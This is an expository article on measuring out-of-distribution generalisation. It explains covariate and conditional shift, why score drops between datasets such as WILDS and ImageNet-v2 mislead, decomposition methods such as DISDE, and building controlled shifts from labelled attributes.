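# Evaluating out-of-distribution generalisation with controlled distribution shifts

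## What a distribution shift is and how generalisation is usually tested

A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is later tested or used on. If a tumour classifier is trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and then used at a fourth, the fourth hospital's slides will differ somewhat from the training slides, perhaps in how the laboratory stains them or in who the patients are. Models often do worse on such data, and out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to do well on it anyway. Researchers test this ability using either natural or controlled shifts. A natural shift already exists between datasets collected in the world, and nobody set its causes. A controlled shift is one that an experimenter defines and sets while holding other properties of the data fixed.

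### Distributions, risk and support

Supervised learning uses pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input such as an image and $y$ is its label, the correct answer. A distribution $p(x, y)$ gives the probability of each pair. The training examples come from a training distribution $p_{tr}$, and the examples used for scoring come from a test distribution $p_{te}$. Researchers can't observe either distribution directly and have only a finite sample from each. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls test data in-distribution when $p_{tr}(x,y) = p_{te}(x,y)$ and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the two differ. Read strictly, this definition counts any difference, however small, so the label "OOD" doesn't indicate how far the test data are from the training data.

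A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on a single prediction. The simplest, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss, the average over everything the distribution could produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With the 0-1 loss, risk is the probability of a mistake, and accuracy is one minus the risk. A model has a separate risk for each distribution, so the same classifier can be wrong on 5% of slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on 30% of slides from another hospital.

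The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives non-zero probability. (For continuous data, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability.) Suppose that 1% of the photographs in a training set show animals at night and that half of the test photographs do. This shift is large but stays inside the training support, and a standard correction is to weight each training example by $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$, which here makes every night photograph count fifty times. Now suppose that the test set contains infrared images and the training set could never have contained one. The denominator is then zero for those images, and the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* warns that the weight would have to be infinite. In practice, the training set has no infrared images to weight.

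### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

A distribution shift between training and test can change how often each input appears, how likely each label is for a given input, or both.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A model that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs faces a covariate shift when it has to classify cartoons, because the images look different but a cat is still labelled "cat". In conditional shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, the same fizzy drink is called "soda" in one region of the United States and "pop" in another, so a model that learned the right word in the first region gives the wrong one in the second.

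Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift and conditional shift with an example whose input is a single number. In training, the inputs cluster around −2 and +2, and the probability of the positive label is $1/(1+e^{-x/0.2})$, a steep curve that makes nearly all inputs above zero positive and nearly all inputs below zero negative. For the covariate shift, they move the clusters to −1 and +1 and keep the same curve. For the conditional shift, they keep the original clusters and replace the curve with one that is high only in a band around zero, so some inputs just below zero now have the positive label and inputs far above zero no longer do.

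A model that had learned the original curve perfectly would still predict correctly after the first change. If a real model fails there, it learned the rule imperfectly, or learned it only in the region where it had data. After the second change, even a perfect model would fail. In the extreme case, all the cat and dog labels could be swapped while the pictures stay the same, and nothing in the test pictures would reveal the swap. No method can generalise to every shift, which is why Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that any work on the problem has to assume something about the type and degree of the shift.

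Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to separate than the formula implies when test inputs fall outside the training support. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that $p_{tr}(y \mid x)$ is not determined for such inputs, because any value fits the training distribution equally well. The average change in labelling over the test inputs is then arbitrary too, however much data is collected. Calling the step from photographs to cartoons a covariate shift therefore relies on knowledge from outside the data, namely that people already agree on what a cartoon cat is. Chen and Xia's own fix is to compare the labels of each test input with those of nearby training inputs.

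Names for these shifts vary across the literature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained of this in 2012, and it has not improved much since. Conditional shift is usually called "concept shift" or "concept drift". Tamang and colleagues call it "semantic shift" and include the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, uses "domain shift" when both factors change together.

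### Ways of learning, with and without new data

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. It relies on this average being close to the risk, the expected loss on test data. This is a reasonable assumption when the training sample is large and the test data come from the training distribution, but it may fail under a shift.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to imitate the answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.

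In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a reward function $r(x, y)$ scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective is to maximise the average reward over the model's own answers $y$. RL therefore needs a way to score answers instead of the example answers that SFT trains the model to copy.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) defines in-context learning (ICL) as generalising from a handful of worked examples of a new task in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. The examples therefore affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt.

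With ICL, "generalisation" can mean performing on shifted data immediately, without any data from the new distribution, or adapting after receiving some. Tamang and colleagues classify methods for covariate shift by the data they can use from the new distribution, called target data: none in domain generalisation, unlabelled data in domain adaptation, and labelled data in transfer learning. The tumour classifier could be used in the fourth hospital immediately, or its developers could first give it fifty labelled slides from there. Its accuracy before receiving the slides and its accuracy afterwards are separate quantities, and a model could easily perform poorly at first but improve quickly.

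In ICL, a shift can also apply to tasks rather than examples. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) explains this with linear regression. Each task has its own hidden coefficient $\beta$, which links inputs to outputs, and the model must infer $\beta$ from the examples in the prompt. If the test coefficient comes from the same distribution as the training coefficients, the task is new but there is no shift. A shift occurs when the distribution over coefficients changes. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats the problem as OOD generalisation over tasks instead of samples, with training tasks drawn from one part of the space of possible tasks and test tasks from outside it. The model adapts to new tasks with or without a shift, but its way of adapting may not work on unfamiliar kinds of task.

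### The standard benchmark

In-distribution testing follows a standard routine. A researcher shuffles a dataset, holds out part of it, trains a model on the rest and scores the model on the held-out part. Shuffling makes the two parts samples of the same distribution. Yu and colleagues point out that a random split is therefore unsuitable for OOD testing, and somebody has to decide how to separate the training data from the test data.

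Researchers usually test generalisation on data from naturally occurring domains, such as hospitals, cameras, countries or drawing styles. They train a model on some domains, test it on others and report how far the score falls. DomainBed, a test-bed built around seven datasets, made this routine for images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to ten datasets, which include satellite images, molecules, online comments and computer code. Each example in WILDS has an input, an answer and a domain label. In some of the datasets, the test domains are new. In others, the test domains also appear in training, and the model is scored on the domain where it does worst. A few datasets combine the two.

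Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, illustrates the procedure. It has 455,954 small image patches from lymph-node slides at five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM on about 302,000 patches from three hospitals, holding out about 34,000 more from the same hospitals. They used patches from the fourth hospital to choose the training settings and 85,054 patches from the fifth to test the model. Average accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% on the fifth, a fall of 22.9 points. Results on the fifth hospital varied a good deal between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

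Six of the ten datasets, with scores from Koh and colleagues, give an idea of the range:

| Dataset | What is new or hard at test | Source of the in-distribution score | In-distribution | OOD | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animal species) | New camera traps | Kept-back data from training cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | New hospital | Kept-back data from training hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
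| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | New countries | Model trained partly on test countries | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Worst demographic group | Average over the whole test set | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW (land use) | Later years, worst region | Model trained partly on test-period data | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Py150 (code completion) | New code repositories | Kept-back data from training repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

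The scores are accuracies of various kinds, except on iWildCam, which uses macro F1, an average over species that gives rare animals the same weight as common ones. Koh and colleagues chose the in-distribution comparison in the third column separately for each dataset, partly according to how much labelled data could be set aside from the test domains, and they called how to measure the drop a "crucial but subtle question". They included only datasets where the drop was large. They left out several shifts that hardly reduced performance, including one between Yelp reviewers and one between driving locations, so the table doesn't show how much damage a typical natural shift does.

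WILDS is now an old benchmark. The three special training methods that Koh and colleagues tried against shift mostly failed to beat plain ERM, except on CivilComments, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* later added unlabelled data so that methods could adapt, but reports that their success was limited there too. Much larger pretrained models have since replaced those of 2020. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, on iWildCam and FMoW.

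The models have changed, but papers still measure generalisation by how much performance drops from in-distribution to OOD data. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports an "ID-to-test drop", which is in-distribution validation accuracy minus OOD test accuracy. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compare two models for tabular data on 40 regression datasets, holding out regions of each as OOD test data. Their own model's performance drops less than its rival's, and they take the smaller drop as evidence of an advantage in the model's structure. Many papers likewise conclude that the model with the smaller drop has generalised better.

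A recent rerun of the Camelyon17 baseline makes the reasoning look less secure. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a single trained network scores 96.6% on held-out patches from its three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two, which are drops of 18 and 29 percentage points. The slides from the hospital with the larger drop may differ more from the training slides, or differ in a way that this network handles badly. They may also be harder for any model, including one trained on them, so it is unclear what the drop measures.

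## Why a fall in score between datasets does not measure the shift

The tumour classifier's 29-point drop mixes two quantities: how much harder the new slides are for any model, and how much this model loses by having trained elsewhere. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two with three scores. SS is the score of a model that trains and is tested on the source domain. TT is the same for the target domain. ST is the score of the source-trained model on the target domain. They define two drops:

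$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{SS - ST}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{(TT - ST)}_{\text{target drop}} + (SS - TT)$$

The last bracket compares two models, each tested on the domain it was trained on. It therefore gives no information about generalisation from one domain to the other, yet the source drop, which most papers report, includes the whole bracket.

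Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on domain A, where it was trained, and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C.

| Shift | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop | SS − TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | 20 |

The source drop is the same on B and C, but the model scores five points lower on B than a model trained on B, and five points higher on C than a model trained on C. A score can also rise between datasets even when the model does worse than one trained on the target. In a further example, a model trained on C scores 70 on C and 80 on A, ten points below the 90 that a model trained on A would score there.

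### What 14,000 shifts showed

Measuring TT requires enough labelled data in every domain to train a model, and most benchmarks supply only a test set for the target. Calderon and colleagues therefore assembled a benchmark of seven language tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and summarisation. Each task has five or six domains, mostly topics such as books or appliances, and the domains have equal amounts of training data. They fine-tuned some models on a source domain and prompted larger ones with a few examples from that domain. They measured more than 14,000 shifts across 21 models.

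Many of the falls were genuine. For fine-tuned models, the most common outcome was that both drops were positive, which happened in over half the shifts in most tasks. However, in five of the seven tasks, SS − TT accounted for between 75% and 96% of the variation in these models' source drops. It accounted for at most 60% of the variation in their target drops, and usually for under 15%.

Some of this is arithmetic, since SS appears both in the source drop and in SS − TT. But TT appears both in the target drop and in SS − TT, so the same arithmetic affects both drops. Calderon and colleagues show that when source and target are drawn independently,

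$$\mathrm{Cov}(SS - TT,\ \text{source drop}) = x + y, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(SS - TT,\ \text{target drop}) = -x + y$$

where $x$ is the variance of SS and $y = \mathrm{Cov}(TT, ST) - \mathrm{Cov}(SS, ST)$. If $y$ were zero, the two relationships would be equally strong. The source drop's is stronger only when a model's score on a new domain follows how hard that domain is more closely than it follows the model's score at home. In those same five tasks, the rank correlation between ST and TT was 0.68 or higher, and between ST and SS it was never above 0.31.

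The target drop can still be large. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model has to find which feature of a product a reviewer is praising or criticising, it averaged 22 to 24 points for large fine-tuned models. The source drop is also not always misleading. If every domain serves equally often as source and as target, SS − TT averages zero and the two drops have the same mean. But when researchers choose targets because they are hard, as they do with "challenge sets" written to make models fail, SS − TT is nearly always positive, and the source drop makes models look more fragile than they are.

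The source drop is also a poor guide to how far apart two domains are. Calderon and colleagues measured the distance between domains by comparing word frequencies. For fine-tuned models on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), this distance had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the source drop and 0.16 with the target drop. For sentiment analysis, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.73. Word frequencies are a crude measure of distance, and a better one might correlate more strongly with either drop, but a large fall in score does not necessarily mean a large shift.

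The target drop is the better of the two measures if only one is available, and Calderon and colleagues recommend it. However, it depends on how much target data the local model gets and how clean that data is, and it does not show what changed between the domains. The falls reported for WILDS mix the two measures. Camelyon17's is a source drop, while GlobalWheat's is closer to a target drop.

### The replication of ImageNet

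A fall in score can be misleading even when the two datasets are meant to be the same. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed its original procedure to make a new test set, ImageNet-v2, and classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the fall to a statistical error in how the new set was assembled. Without their analysis, the fall would suggest that the classifiers were fragile under even a very slight shift.

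The error involves selection frequency, a measure of image quality. Several annotators see an image with a proposed label, and the selection frequency is the share who accept the label. Confusing or mislabelled images get low values, and classifiers do worse on them. Recht and colleagues knew this, so they chose new images from the photo site Flickr whose selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet.

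But each image had only about ten annotators, so each measurement was noisy. Suppose an ImageNet photograph and a Flickr photograph both measure 75%. ImageNet's builders had already removed most poor images, while the Flickr pool was unfiltered. The Flickr photograph is therefore more likely to be a poorer image that measured too high by chance, and the ImageNet photograph a better one that measured too low. Matching on the measured value pairs good ImageNet images with slightly worse Flickr images, even though the noise isn't biased toward either dataset.

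Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip each fair coin ten times and keep the few that land heads every time, their records will match those of the rigged coins. But if you flip the kept coins again, about half will land tails.

They also give a simple model of the bias. If true selection frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution in ImageNet and a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution on Flickr, and $n$ annotators judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

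$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten annotators, 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With forty annotators the figure is 9%, and it approaches zero as the number of annotators grows.

To see how much this mattered, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both sets to forty new annotators each. Average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, whereas in the original measurements the new set had been slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. Stricter screening of annotators probably explains why both figures rose, but it is unlikely to explain why the order reversed, because annotators couldn't tell which set an image came from. The original data provided similar evidence, since the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points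 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten.

They then estimated how accurate classifiers would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Averaged over the classifiers, accuracy originally fell by 11.7 points (± 1.0) between the two datasets. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the fall to 5.7 points. Those measurements are still noisy, and a standard correction for the remaining bias reduced the fall to 4.6 points. Modelling the annotators' noise explicitly left a fall of 3.6 points (± 1.5).

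Even those 3.6 points don't measure fragility alone. The correction ignores that some annotators are stricter than others. ImageNet's images had also passed two rounds of human judgement several years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. Years of tuning classifiers against the old test set could also have contributed.

A lower share of clear images can itself be considered a distribution shift, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that it deserves study. But Recht and colleagues had tried to hold image quality fixed, so nobody thought they were testing that shift, and nobody could tell from the fall in accuracy that the attempt had failed.

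### Other differences that travel with a dataset

The ImageNet replication was an unusually careful attempt to copy a dataset, so ordinary pairs of datasets are likely to differ more. *One task to rule them all* (2025), a paper on classifying network traffic, argues that any two independently collected datasets differ in distribution, even if they represent exactly the same task. Several of these differences can change a model's score even when the shift a researcher wants to study is absent.

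A difference in difficulty is probably the most common reason that a fall in score does not measure the shift. A model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones scores 88% on a dataset in which four fifths of the questions are easy, but 74% on one in which two fifths are. Its score falls by 14 points although its accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty, so two benchmarks for the same skill can be mismatched or can leave parts of the range uncovered.

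A difference in difficulty can itself be part of the shift, however. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorts problems into ten levels by how well language models do on them, then trains models on one level and tests them on others. Generalisation was limited and got worse as the gap between levels widened. A harder test set may therefore lower a score both because it is harder for any model and because the model trained on easier material, and the fall in score between datasets includes both effects.

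Wrong labels produce a similar fall. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Earlier re-annotation covered 5,984 of the analysed questions and flagged 374 (6.25%) as errors. The rate was 4.70% in science and mathematics and 6.98% in other subjects. If all the flagged questions have wrong answer keys, a model that knew every answer would score about two points lower in the other subjects than in science and mathematics. The flagged questions also had much higher estimated difficulty than the rest, based on models' answers, so wrong labels can easily be mistaken for difficulty.

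Whether scores fall can also depend on how the questions are written, even when the source material is the same. *Test of Time* (2025) examines whether language models do worse on questions about research papers that appeared after their training data ended. Eight leading models showed no such decline over 26 months on questions that a language model had written from the papers, but they did decline on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers.

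The last difference is overlap with pretraining data. Language models learn from so much text that a supposedly new test set may already be in it, and a model that has memorised the answers will look robust. Comparing models trained before and after a benchmark's release doesn't isolate the effect of this overlap, because the newer models are also more capable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) instead gives the same model each question twice, once in the published wording and once in a paraphrase. The model should do equally well on both if it has the skill, and better on the original if it memorised the question. This is a small controlled shift, and it is valid only to the extent that the paraphrases change nothing but the wording.

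### Splitting a fall into three parts

When many things change at once, statistical methods may be able to separate their effects afterwards. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which splits a rise in loss into parts due to covariate shift and a part due to conditional shift.

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the target distribution. For a fixed model $f$, let $R_P(x)$ be its average loss on input $x$ when labels follow $P$, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss on the same input when labels follow $Q$. The total rise in loss is

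$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]$$

The obvious way to split this is to change one thing at a time. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write it as a change of inputs followed by a change of labelling:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_P(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]\big) + \mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X) - R_P(X)]$$

Both parts need $R_P$ at inputs drawn from $Q$. If some of those inputs never occur in training, $R_P$ is undefined there, which is the difficulty that Chen and Xia raised about labelling outside the training support. Cai and colleagues avoid it by comparing labels only on inputs that both distributions supply. They define a shared distribution $S$ with density

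$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

which is high where $p$ and $q$ are both high, and close to zero where either is. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P(X)]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)]$ leaves the total unchanged and gives three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] ={}& \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) && \text{familiar inputs}\\
&+ \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] && \text{conditional shift}\\
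&+ \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big) && \text{new inputs}
\end{aligned}$$

The familiar-inputs term is large when the target has more of the cases that the model already did badly on in training. The conditional-shift term is large when the same inputs tend to have different labels in the target and the model scores lower as a result. The new-inputs term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

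Nobody can sample from $S$ directly, so Cai and colleagues approximate it by reweighting examples from $P$ and $Q$. They train a second classifier to predict whether an input comes from $P$ (training) or $Q$ (target). Each training example gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from training. Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct dataset therefore get almost no weight. These weights assume that the two samples are the same size, and unequal samples need an adjustment.

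The main example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was trained on people in West Virginia, and its accuracy is about 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Familiar inputs account for 0.78 points of the fall, conditional shift for 6.29 and new inputs for 1.35. These add up to 8.4, which agrees with the rounded accuracies. The standard errors are around one point or less, so the familiar-inputs term may well be zero, but the conditional-shift term is clearly not.

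This result suggests that reweighting the West Virginian data to resemble Maryland's population would help little. People with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of being employed in the two states, so some unrecorded characteristic may matter. Here it was education, which Cai and colleagues had left out on purpose. Marylanders tend to be better educated, and education affects employment. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginians, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

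The example also shows that whether a shift counts as conditional depends on what the dataset records. When the dataset omits education, the relation between a person's recorded characteristics and employment appears to change at the state border. Much of that change turns out to be a difference in how common certain kinds of people are once education is included.

With covariate shift, the remedy depends on which of the two input terms is large. Cai and colleagues trained one employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. New inputs accounted for 17.2 points of the fall, and the other two terms were close to zero. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another version, the training data overrepresented young people but included older ones. The familiar-inputs term was 2.0 points and the new-inputs term was 5.2. Reweighting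 the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

They also used DISDE to study why DANN, a method designed to cope with shift, had failed on FMoW, the satellite-image dataset in WILDS. DANN trains a network so that its representations of old and new images are hard to tell apart. Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to these internal features instead of to raw pixels. With ordinary training, the two input terms accounted for 7.4 points of the fall and conditional shift for none. With DANN, the input terms shrank to 1.7 points, but conditional shift grew to 5.3. DANN had made the features of old and new images more similar, but the relation between features and labels now differed between the two periods. The total fall hardly changed, so on its own it would have shown only that DANN didn't help much.

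Even after such a split, averages can hide large falls in subgroups. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. One group of patients might account for nearly all of that small fall. Their method, SHIFT, tests for covariate and conditional shifts that cause a large fall in any sizeable subgroup, then searches for a few variables that could explain it. The user has to decide in advance how large a subgroup and a fall must be to matter.

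### The case for staying with natural data

With DISDE, experimenters can still use natural shifts and learn something about their causes. One good reason to use natural shifts is that experimenters can only build the shifts they think of. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing benchmarks had implicitly concentrated on covariate shift, and examines which shifts occur in tabular data. Its test-bed, WhyShift, uses census, taxi and traffic-accident records, mostly to compare different places.

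They examined 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In their main analysis, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of these pairs, though their introduction gives the figure as 80%. On either figure, a benchmark made only of covariate shifts would have missed the main cause of the fall in most pairs.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing variables, such as local economic conditions that affect income but aren't in the dataset. They expect conditional shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) draws the same contrast. The 87.2% figure therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to photographs.

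For seven shifts, Liu and colleagues also trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each and checked whether accuracy on the source predicted accuracy on the target. The last column gives the share of variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

| Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | Fit of source to target accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
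| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

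The two income shifts produce nearly the same fall in score, 10.3 and 11.2 points, but they differ in how well source scores guide model selection. Choosing the model that does best on the source is sensible when going from younger to older Californians, but close to useless when going from California to Puerto Rico. The rankings of training methods also changed between conditional shifts, so a method that does best on one natural shift may not do best on another.

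Strong covariate shifts were so scarce among the natural shifts in these data that Liu and colleagues had to create one for the comparison. They sampled mostly people aged 25 or under for the source and mostly older people for the target.

### Where statistical adjustment fails

DISDE needs labelled examples from the target to estimate $R_Q$, though fewer than training a new model would take. It also requires the two distributions to overlap. If no input is plausible under both, neither $S$ nor the decomposition exists. If only a few inputs are, the conditional-shift term describes only those, and any change of labelling elsewhere is counted in the new-inputs term. The method handles only average losses, so it can't directly split a fall in macro F1 or worst-group score, which WILDS uses for several of its datasets.

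Finding which variables a conditional shift involves is even harder. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that source and target samples are unpaired, so nobody sees the same person's outcome under both Californian and Puerto Rican conditions. An analyst has to estimate how the label depends on the input separately in each place, then subtract one from the other, and the errors in both estimates accumulate. The estimated difference may therefore appear to involve many variables even if only one or two matter.

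Unrecorded variables are a more basic problem. If target labels are available, a missing variable such as education shows up as conditional shift, so the analyst can see that something is wrong. Without target labels, the analyst has to predict performance on the target by reweighting source examples, and a missing variable biases that prediction without warning. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies this case for text. A variable can be missing because it lies outside the text, like the writer's identity, or because it is in the text but gets lost when a model turns the words into numbers.

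A standard adjustment combines reweighting with a second model that predicts the loss on each example. It gives the right answer if either component is right, provided two assumptions hold. Expected loss must be the same in source and target given all the relevant variables, and every case that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. In practice, the adjustment uses only the variables captured by the model's representation, so both assumptions must hold when only those variables are taken into account.

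Lin and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The source was MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, and the targets were two altered versions from MATH-Perturb. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic needed to solve the problem. Lin and colleagues had the answers to the altered problems, so they could compare the adjusted estimates with GPT-4.1's real performance. The estimates overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both versions, by more when the logic had changed.

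One of their diagnostics suggests why. It measures overlap and equals 1 when the model used for the adjustment cannot distinguish the source from the target. For most of the models they tried, it was close to 1 even for the problems with altered logic. A representation that barely distinguishes the two sets gives every source problem nearly the same weight, so the adjustment has little effect. GPT-4.1's own representation showed a much larger difference and was the least affected by omitted variables.

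Lin and colleagues propose to bound the bias instead of removing it:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how poorly the second model predicts the loss, and $\nu$ measures how unequal the weights are. The analyst can estimate both from the data. $C_Y$ describes how much the missing variables would add to predicting the loss, $C_D$ describes how much they would add to telling source from target, and $\rho$ describes how closely those two contributions are related. The analyst can't estimate these three without the missing variables and has to assume values for them, perhaps by hiding some known variables and seeing how much that matters. Adding the bound to the adjusted loss gives a worst case.

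The assumed values make a large difference. When Lin and colleagues trained models to do well in the worst case, the best value of the product $\rho C_Y C_D$ was around 0.8 for a dataset of emotional sentences and around 0.06 for a hate speech dataset. Performance declined again well above those values. Lin and colleagues could find the best values only because they had target labels to check against.

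They had stronger evidence from a set of Amazon reviews, where they generated the labels themselves from ten known features of the text and then hid some of those features from the model. This let them calculate the strength of the missing variables exactly, and their method's advantage over the standard adjustment grew as that strength increased. Cai and colleagues had also checked DISDE by withholding a variable whose effect they understood. In both cases, the adjustment was easiest to trust where the researchers had set part of the shift themselves. Building shifts from labelled attributes relies on the same idea.

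## Building a shift from labelled attributes

Many datasets record several properties of each example besides its label, such as the hospital a tissue slide came from, or the hair colour and age of the person in a face photograph. An experimenter can use these attributes to split the examples into training and test sets that differ in a known way, without collecting new data. *ControlledShifts* (2026) applies this idea to trajectory prediction, which means forecasting where moving objects will go. One function describes each recorded scenario, and another uses the description to assign the scenario to training or to a withheld test set. Both sets come from the same collection, so they share a format and a recording quality, which separately collected datasets often don't.

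### Three shifts on coloured shapes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, turned this approach into a general framework. Each input $x$ has attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, and each attribute has a finite set of values. One attribute is the label. The others are nuisance attributes, which the classifier should learn to ignore. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

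$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\; p(x \mid y^{1:K})$$

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what inputs with that combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that only the first factor differs between training and test. For example, red hearts may be common in training and rare at test, but in both cases they are drawn from the same distribution of red hearts.

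Their running example is dSprites, a set of computer-drawn hearts, ellipses and squares that vary in position, size and angle. Wiles and colleagues coloured the shapes red, green or blue, and the model has to name the shape. In the test set, all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common. The training set departs from this in one of three ways:

| Shift | Training set | What changes at test | What stays fixed |
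|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Each shape nearly always has its own colour | Which shapes go with which colours | How common each shape and each colour is |
| Low-data drift | Very few blue images | How common blue is | The mix of shapes within each colour |
| Unseen values | No blue images | Blue appears for the first time | The mix of shapes within red and green |

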